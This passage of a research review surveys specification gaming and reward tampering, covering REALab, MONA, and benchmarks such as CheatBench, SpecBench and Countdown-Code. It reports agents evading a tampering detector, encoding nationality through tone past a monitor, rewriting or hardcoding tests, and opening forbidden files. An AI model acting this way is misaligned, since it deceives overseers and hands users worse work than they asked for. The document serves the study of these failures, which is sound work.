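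The researchers tested the method in REALab, a simulated 3D world in which the distance between two blocks stores the feedback. The agent can change the feedback by pushing or throwing the blocks. Its task is to collect small apples worth 1 each, then stand on a sensor to unlock a door and take a large apple worth 10, which ends the episode. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the observed feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10. They tried two standard kinds of learning algorithm: Q-learning, which estimates how good each action is, and policy gradients, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly.

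| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained on rewards it could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

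The last agent had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6 per cent tampering rate was probably accidental. Decoupled approval with policy gradients brought tampering down to that level, but much of the improvement came from short-sighted approval alone. Agents trained with only short-sighted approval tampered when they came across the blocks on their way to the apples, but did not go looking for them.

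Penalising detected tampering failed because the agent learned to evade the detector. The detector had caught every case of tampering by an ordinary agent that it had not seen before. But an agent trained against it learned to move between the two blocks, shifting each a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46 per cent of episodes.

The experiment supports using the method against tampering, but only when good supervision is available. The approval scores came from a neural network trained on the true rewards, and most agents learned from roughly 100 million steps. People could not supply that much feedback, and their judgements would contain the kind of errors that let the robot hand fool its evaluator.

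### Approving plans before seeing the results

Researchers at Google DeepMind later applied short-sighted training to language models. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) addresses exploits that take several steps, where an early action earns little but sets up a large reward later. Ordinary reinforcement learning reinforces the early action because of that later reward. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", trains each action only on its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be, made without seeing the outcome. An action that sets up an exploit then gains nothing unless the overseer thinks it is a good idea.

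In one experiment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for correct tests, whether or not they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write very simple tests, which its poor code passed. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured score but did better on separate, high-quality tests. The setting was somewhat artificial, because the researchers prompted the model to be a "bad programmer" so it would have room to improve.

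A second experiment used invented loan applications. The model had to rewrite each application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the rewritten text alone. The researchers made nationality a perfect guide to the rewarded decision, while cash flow matched that decision only 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. After ordinary training, the model scored higher than it could have without knowing the nationality, because it had learned to convey nationality through tone. It described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. MONA reached about the best score possible without nationality, and changing the nationality made no difference to its decisions.

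The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce hidden signals, but it is weaker evidence that monitoring causes them. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty and rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still encoded nationality in the same way. They think the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before training.

In a third, much simpler setting, an agent earned reward for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. With a long planning horizon, the agent blocked the camera with one box and then pushed both boxes in, whereas with MONA it pushed in one box as intended.

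MONA's protection depends on keeping actual outcomes out of the approval. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval in the loan task on the decisions of a frozen copy of the model, the agent learned to influence the copy through the tone of its summaries, and nationality affected decisions again. MONA also does not prevent exploits that fit into a single step, such as code that simply lists the expected test answers. The agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about its current action.

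The main drawback of MONA is that the agent cannot learn good strategies that the overseer fails to appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues say that AlphaGo's Move 37 would be difficult or impossible to achieve with it. There is no objective way to tell a brilliant surprise from a harmful one, so a method that discourages every plan people don't understand will discourage both. In early 2025 they thought this drawback outweighed its benefits for the systems of the time, and recommended better monitoring first.

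### Is this a good way to divide the problem?

Wentworth questioned whether the post's division into three challenges was natural, and also asked why designers would need to worry about anything else if they could faithfully capture the human concept of a task. Krakovna replied that they would still have to implement the reward function on correct assumptions about the environment and make sure the agent did not tamper with it. In Krakovna's terms, capturing the task belongs to the design specification (the objective as stated), while the other two challenges belong to the implementation specification (the objective as it exists in running code and hardware).

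This answers Wentworth's question about tampering. Even a perfect definition of good traffic has to run on a computer that the system might be able to alter. But not all false assumptions are implementation problems. Alice's reward was wrong as stated because she had not thought of lava, and the designers of the Lego task wrote their mistaken assumption about the brick's height into the reward. The bug that let the robot's legs overlap fits Krakovna's description better, since it was in the simulator's code.

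Krakovna and Ramana Kumar, who both co-wrote the post, had set out these two levels in a 2019 scheme that separated tampering from specification gaming. In that scheme, gaming arises when the stated reward differs from the best one the designer could have written, and tampering arises when the running system differs from the stated objective. They also linked each problem to a different form of Goodhart's law. Gaming corresponds to pushing a measure to an extreme, while tampering corresponds to interfering with something that affects the measure but not the goal.

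The 2020 post classifies tampering as a type of specification gaming. Whether it belongs there depends on what "literal specification" means. A traffic system that overwrites its reward satisfies the program on the computer, but not the objective its designers stated. Everitt and colleagues, including Krakovna and Kumar, classify the two differently in a 2021 revision of their paper. They don't count gaming a reward function as reward tampering, but they describe tampering with the function's inputs as a type of gaming.

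They also point out that an ordinary formal model of an environment does not settle whether an agent has tampered with its reward function, because someone first has to decide which parts of the environment count as that function. For example, nudging drivers' preferences is tampering if those preferences are part of a traffic system's specification, but it exploits a badly chosen reward if the specification just says to satisfy drivers and their preferences are part of the world.

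The division is therefore a poor way to sort examples, but it is useful for checking remedies, because a solution to one challenge often depends on another already being solved. Decoupled approval addresses tampering but needs a supervisor who already knows which actions are good. Inverse reward design can handle unfamiliar environments, but only after the designer has found a reward that works in familiar ones.

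## Is the specification to blame, and do more capable systems game more?

Krakovna and colleagues blamed gaming on misspecified tasks "rather than any flaw in the RL algorithm". They also expected correct specification to matter more as algorithms improve, because a stronger algorithm may find loopholes that a weaker one misses. Researchers have since tested both claims.

### Larger networks, worse results

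Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran an early controlled test of the claim that more capable systems game more, in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks: driving cars in traffic, setting COVID restrictions, giving insulin to a diabetic patient, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on each flawed reward and measured the true reward separately. They varied capability mainly by changing the size of the agent's neural network, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the task. In some tasks they also varied the training time, the precision of the agent's actions or the quality of its observations.

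In one traffic task, the agent controls a car that has to merge onto a highway. The true goal is a short average commute, but the agent earns reward for a high average speed. Agents with small networks merged, which slowed the other cars slightly. Agents with large networks stopped on the ramp and never merged. Suppose there are ten cars, and merging slows all of them to 24 metres per second. If the tenth car stays on the ramp, the other nine can drive at 30, and the average rises to 27 even though the tenth car never reaches its destination.

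For five of the nine flawed rewards, the true reward fell as networks grew. In four of those five cases, it fell abruptly at a certain size, so tests on smaller agents would have given little warning.

The other four rewards caused no such decline. One Riverraid reward encouraged the agent to stay alive and shoot as little as possible, while the true reward was the game score. Larger agents flew better, survived longer and scored more, although some exploited a bug that kept the plane from moving. With another Riverraid reward, larger networks didn't reduce the true reward but longer training eventually did, so the answer can depend on whether capability means network size or training time.

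Whether more capable systems game more also depends on what one counts as the true goal. The larger insulin agents reduced the patient's health risk more than the smaller ones did. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because their true reward was based on the cost to a patient who couldn't afford much insulin. The experiments support the post's claim that a better optimiser can make a flawed reward more harmful, but they don't show that it usually will.

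### Reasoning training and today's agents

Language models allow a different test, because developers often release versions of a model from both before and after reasoning training, which is reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers, mostly to math and coding problems that a program can check. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four such pairs in eight settings. In one setting, a sales assistant can meet its quota only by recording invalid sales. In another, a customer-service assistant can withhold the feedback link from angry customers. In two others, the model is asked to write code that passes a set of tests, one of which is wrong.

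In all four pairs, the version with more reasoning training gamed more often, by 32 to 170 per cent. The smallest rise was in a pair whose first model had already learned from examples of reasoning. On average, gaming rose by 301 per cent in the coding settings and 43 per cent in the others.

Reasoning training changes models' habits but also makes them more capable, and some of the earlier models couldn't get far enough in the harder settings to game them. Letting the same model think for longer is a cleaner way to vary capability. All six models gamed more overall at high reasoning effort than at low, but the error bars overlapped for three of them, and every model gamed less in at least one setting. Two Claude models gamed as much or more with no reasoning. More thinking therefore has a weaker and less consistent effect than more training.

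In September 2026, Phan and colleagues published CheatBench, which tests nine newer agents on ten kinds of task. In most of them, the researchers plant a clue that leads to an answer the agent isn't supposed to use. For example, an agent has to work out a photograph's location from what the image shows, but the metadata points to a file of coordinates. Noticing the clue is allowed, but trying to read the file counts as cheating. The average cheating rate ranged from 11.2 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.7.

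These rates show what agents do when honest work keeps failing, which is useful to know but narrower than a forecast for everyday work. In the photograph task, the checking program accepts only places near a random point unrelated to the real location, so an honest agent would normally fail however well it did.

Phan and colleagues also tested two older models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on some of the same tasks. The older models found fewer of the planted clues than three newer ones, which suggests lower capability. When they did find one, they cheated less often, which suggests a difference in disposition. The trend isn't uniform across tasks. GPT-5 cheated in 5 per cent of protein-design tasks, compared with 70 per cent for the newer GPT-6 Astra, but in creative writing GPT-5 cheated in 95 per cent and GPT-6 Astra in 35 per cent.

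The large differences in cheating between recent models are hard to explain by capability alone. Claude Opus 5 cheated at an average rate of 48.8 per cent in the nine categories other than sycophancy, while its successor, Opus 5.5, averaged about 11 per cent.

Training is a likely reason, but comparisons of finished models can't isolate its effect. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, warns that such comparisons mix the effects of scale with those of training, prompting, architecture and task choice. The software around a model matters too. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 cheated at a rate of 41.6 per cent in the company's own agent software and 96.6 per cent in a general-purpose alternative. But the rates of six models using the same general-purpose software still ranged from 49.2 to 96.6 per cent.

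### Stronger models and long programs

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), a test of large coding projects, suggests the opposite about capability. It gave coding agents 30 tasks, from a data parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could see tests of individual features, but not a second set of tests that combined those features. The researchers measured reward hacking as the difference between the pass rates on the two sets.

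Every model passed nearly all the visible tests. Stronger models had smaller gaps between visible and hidden test results because they passed more of the hidden tests. The gap grew with the size of the project. Its 90th percentile, a measure of the worst cases, rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code.

This measure counts any program that passes the visible tests and fails the hidden ones, whatever the reason. Often the agent had written each feature of a database separately, and the features didn't work together. Zhao and colleagues say that this isn't deliberate, and that deliberate exploits were rare. A weaker model may fail the hidden tests because it can't build the whole system. The result therefore shows that stronger models do more of the intended work, but it is weaker evidence of whether they would use a loophole if they saw one.

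One of the rare exploits fits the post's prediction closely. An agent had to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. It wrote a genuine one that passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the hidden ones. Later in the same run, it wrote a 2,900-line table of the expected outputs for the visible tests, which passed 97 per cent of those tests and none of the hidden ones. A separate search program chose between the attempts by their visible scores, so it discarded the real compiler and left the user with a worse program than less searching would have produced.

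### The same loophole, different models

If misspecification alone caused gaming, models trained with the same flawed reward should game it to a similar degree. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight small language models on an arithmetic puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model writes its answer in one file, and a second file contains the test that checks it. The model can edit both files, so it can earn the reward by solving the puzzle, changing the target or rewriting the test to always pass.

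Only two of the eight models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. The other six got better at the puzzle, even though the loophole was available throughout.

The researchers then added a step before the reinforcement learning, training the honest models to imitate about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, of which about 1.2 per cent cheated. The models still hardly ever cheated at first, but several began to do so within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. One, Qwen2.5-7B, eventually cheated on 96 per cent of puzzles. Llama 3.1-8B almost never cheated, even after the same training.

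A flawed reward therefore makes gaming possible, but a model also needs a disposition to game, which can come from earlier training. The post's contrast between the task and the algorithm leaves out this disposition. Khalifa and colleagues kept the reward and learning algorithm the same before and after the extra training, and changed only the models' starting habits.

A bad specification still helped create those habits. The researchers followed the common practice of keeping every o4-mini solution that passed the test, so solutions that cheated through the loophole ended up in the training data.

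The opportunity to game and the disposition to do so can both be observed in finished models too. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models multi-step computing tasks that they could do honestly or by a shortcut. The harder versions of the tasks required more honest work but offered the same shortcuts.

| Model | Tasks completed | Runs with an exploit | Runs with an exploit, harder versions |
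|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 were about equally successful, but only o3 used exploits on the standard tasks. The two DeepSeek models share a base model, and the one trained mainly by reinforcement learning used exploits far more often. Thaman notes that their later training also differed in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

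Thaman removed opportunities for exploits by protecting the scoring files, checking intermediate steps and restricting what the models could read. For all the models taken together, exploits fell from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent of runs, with almost no change in the share of tasks completed. In one task, o3 had copied the answers from a folder meant for the grading program. When Thaman removed the folder, o3 did the work honestly. This is good evidence for the post's advice to fix the specification, even if the specification isn't the only cause.

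### Does it help to say what you want?

Phan and colleagues found that a small change in a prompt's wording can greatly affect how often a model games a test. They repeated another researcher's test, in which an agent plays chess and can secretly consult a chess engine. The original prompt described the test as a measure of the agent's ability to beat "current best-in-class chess algorithms", which no language model can do by its own play. The researchers changed this to a measure of its chess ability "with other players". GPT-6 Astra then consulted the engine in 15 per cent of games, down from 90 per cent, and Claude Fable 5.1 in none, down from 30 per cent, across 20 games each.

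This supports the post's explanation, because the researchers changed only the stated task and the models gamed less. But neither sentence mentions the engine, so the new prompt doesn't close the loophole. It makes an impossible task look possible, which may remove the reason to cheat without making the rules much clearer.

The researchers also tried adding explicit reminders to the CheatBench tasks. The averages below cover all ten categories.

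| Agent | No reminder | "submit your own work" | "Don't cheat!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 47% | 4% | 3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46% | 16% | 13% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 37% | 22% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 80% | 59% |

Adding one sentence to the instructions stopped most of GPT-6 Astra's cheating, which suggests that it had been exploiting gaps in them. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated slightly more when told to do its own work, and still cheated more than half the time when told not to cheat. Better instructions alone can't fully solve the problem if a model disregards them.

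In one recorded case, Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein for a test of its own abilities. After seven failed designs, it found a colleague's submission and wrote that it shouldn't look at the submission or copy it. Its next command opened the file. The model had correctly described what the user wanted, so it had understood the instructions but didn't follow them.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues went further and told models not to use the particular exploit in each setting. This reduced gaming for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which already had a low rate, but did not eliminate it. They expect such instructions to work less well in practice, because users won't know every possible exploit in advance.

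### Poor exploration or a poor reward?

Some researchers put part of the blame on how agents learn. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted AI Safety Gridworlds to text and trained language models on them with reinforcement learning. The Gridworlds are a set of small test environments from 2017 that four of the post's authors helped create. Each environment gives the model a visible reward and also records a hidden score for how well it does what the designers wanted.

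The intended task in Boat Race is to complete laps, but the model earns reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. Trained models learned to step on and off a single arrow. Çağatan and Zhao call this a failure of exploration because the models were competent enough to find an easy source of reward immediately, so they never tried a full lap. Larger models, more detailed feedback on individual steps and incentives to vary their output didn't solve the problem.

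Their figures suggest that the reward was also at fault. The larger trained models earned a visible reward of about 22 by going back and forth. A much larger model, which the researchers had not trained on the task, completed laps almost perfectly and earned 24. Its hidden score was 48, compared with about 0 for going back and forth. A model that switched from going back and forth to completing laps would therefore have gained only about two points of visible reward, a weak incentive.

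In another environment, a shortcut brings a penalty only when a supervisor is present. When the supervisor is away, the shortcut earns more than the safe path, so an agent that explores thoroughly would end up taking it. When a prompt encouraged exploration, the model tried more routes at first, then found the shortcut and kept using it.

Poor exploration better explains the results in a third environment, where the reward matches the goal. The model loses a point for every step until it reaches its destination, but falling into water also ends the attempt. Most of the models learned to walk into the water. In one run, the largest model reached the destination and earned close to the maximum, so the same reward could lead to the right behaviour. Walking into the water does reflect a weakness in learning, much like the Lego arm that settled for an easy reward before it discovered stacking.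 But it isn't specification gaming in the post's sense, because the model also fails by the stated objective.

### When the reward is correct

An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a reward that is always right. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), which shares four authors with the post, studies this problem. Goal misgeneralisation happens when a model does well in training, then competently pursues an unintended goal when circumstances change.

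In their main example, an agent has to visit coloured spheres in an order it doesn't know. During training, it shares the environment with an expert that visits them correctly, and it learns to follow the expert. The researchers then replace the expert with a partner that always chooses a wrong order. The agent follows this partner too, skilfully avoiding obstacles while collecting repeated penalties. It was never rewarded for following anyone, but in training, following the expert led to the same behaviour as visiting the spheres in the right order, so the agent couldn't learn the difference from its rewards.

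*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a simpler case from a video game. The agent earns a reward if and only if it collects a coin, but it learns to go to the end of the level, because in training it usually collected the coin when it did so.

These cases differ from gaming in how the agent scores on the stated reward. The CoastRunners boat scored high while doing the wrong thing, but the sphere agent gets a low score when it wrongly follows the bad partner. Correcting the reward would have helped with the boat, but the sphere agent's reward was already correct.

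Whether this refutes the post depends on how broadly one reads "specification". Shah and colleagues mean the function that scores behaviour, and a correct specification in that sense is not enough. Krakovna and colleagues also include the choice of training environment, so they could say that a designer who trains an agent only with reliable partners has misspecified the task. This broader definition answers the objection but makes the post's claim hard to disprove, since one could describe almost any failure as a poor choice of training environment.

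The broad reading does give useful advice. In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent had to collect apples and could pick up shields against monsters. Agents trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around, and they kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. Training on 100-step episodes fixed this without changing the reward, because the agents then experienced a world without monsters. It is hard to know in advance which variations will matter.

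### Gaming in training and gaming in use

The post's main examples come from training, when a high score makes the behaviour that produced it more likely. A language model usually stops learning this way before people use it, so a model that fakes a result for a user may receive no reward for doing so and may be repeating behaviour it learned in training.

Khalifa and colleagues found that models that had learned to cheat on the arithmetic puzzle also cheated on ordinary programming problems, for example by copying expected answers into their code. This could help explain why reasoning training increased gaming most in Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' coding settings, since developers use many coding tasks in that training. But the researchers couldn't see how the leading companies trained their models, so they couldn't tell how much of the gaming came from rewarded exploits and how much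 from the general style of reasoning that the training encourages.

Developers who can't find every flaw in their rewards can still try to stop the unwanted behaviour from spreading. One method, inoculation prompting, adds to the training prompts an instruction that justifies the behaviour. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) explains that the aim is for the model to associate the behaviour with that unusual instruction, so that it doesn't carry over to normal use. The reward remains flawed, and the model may still exploit it during training.
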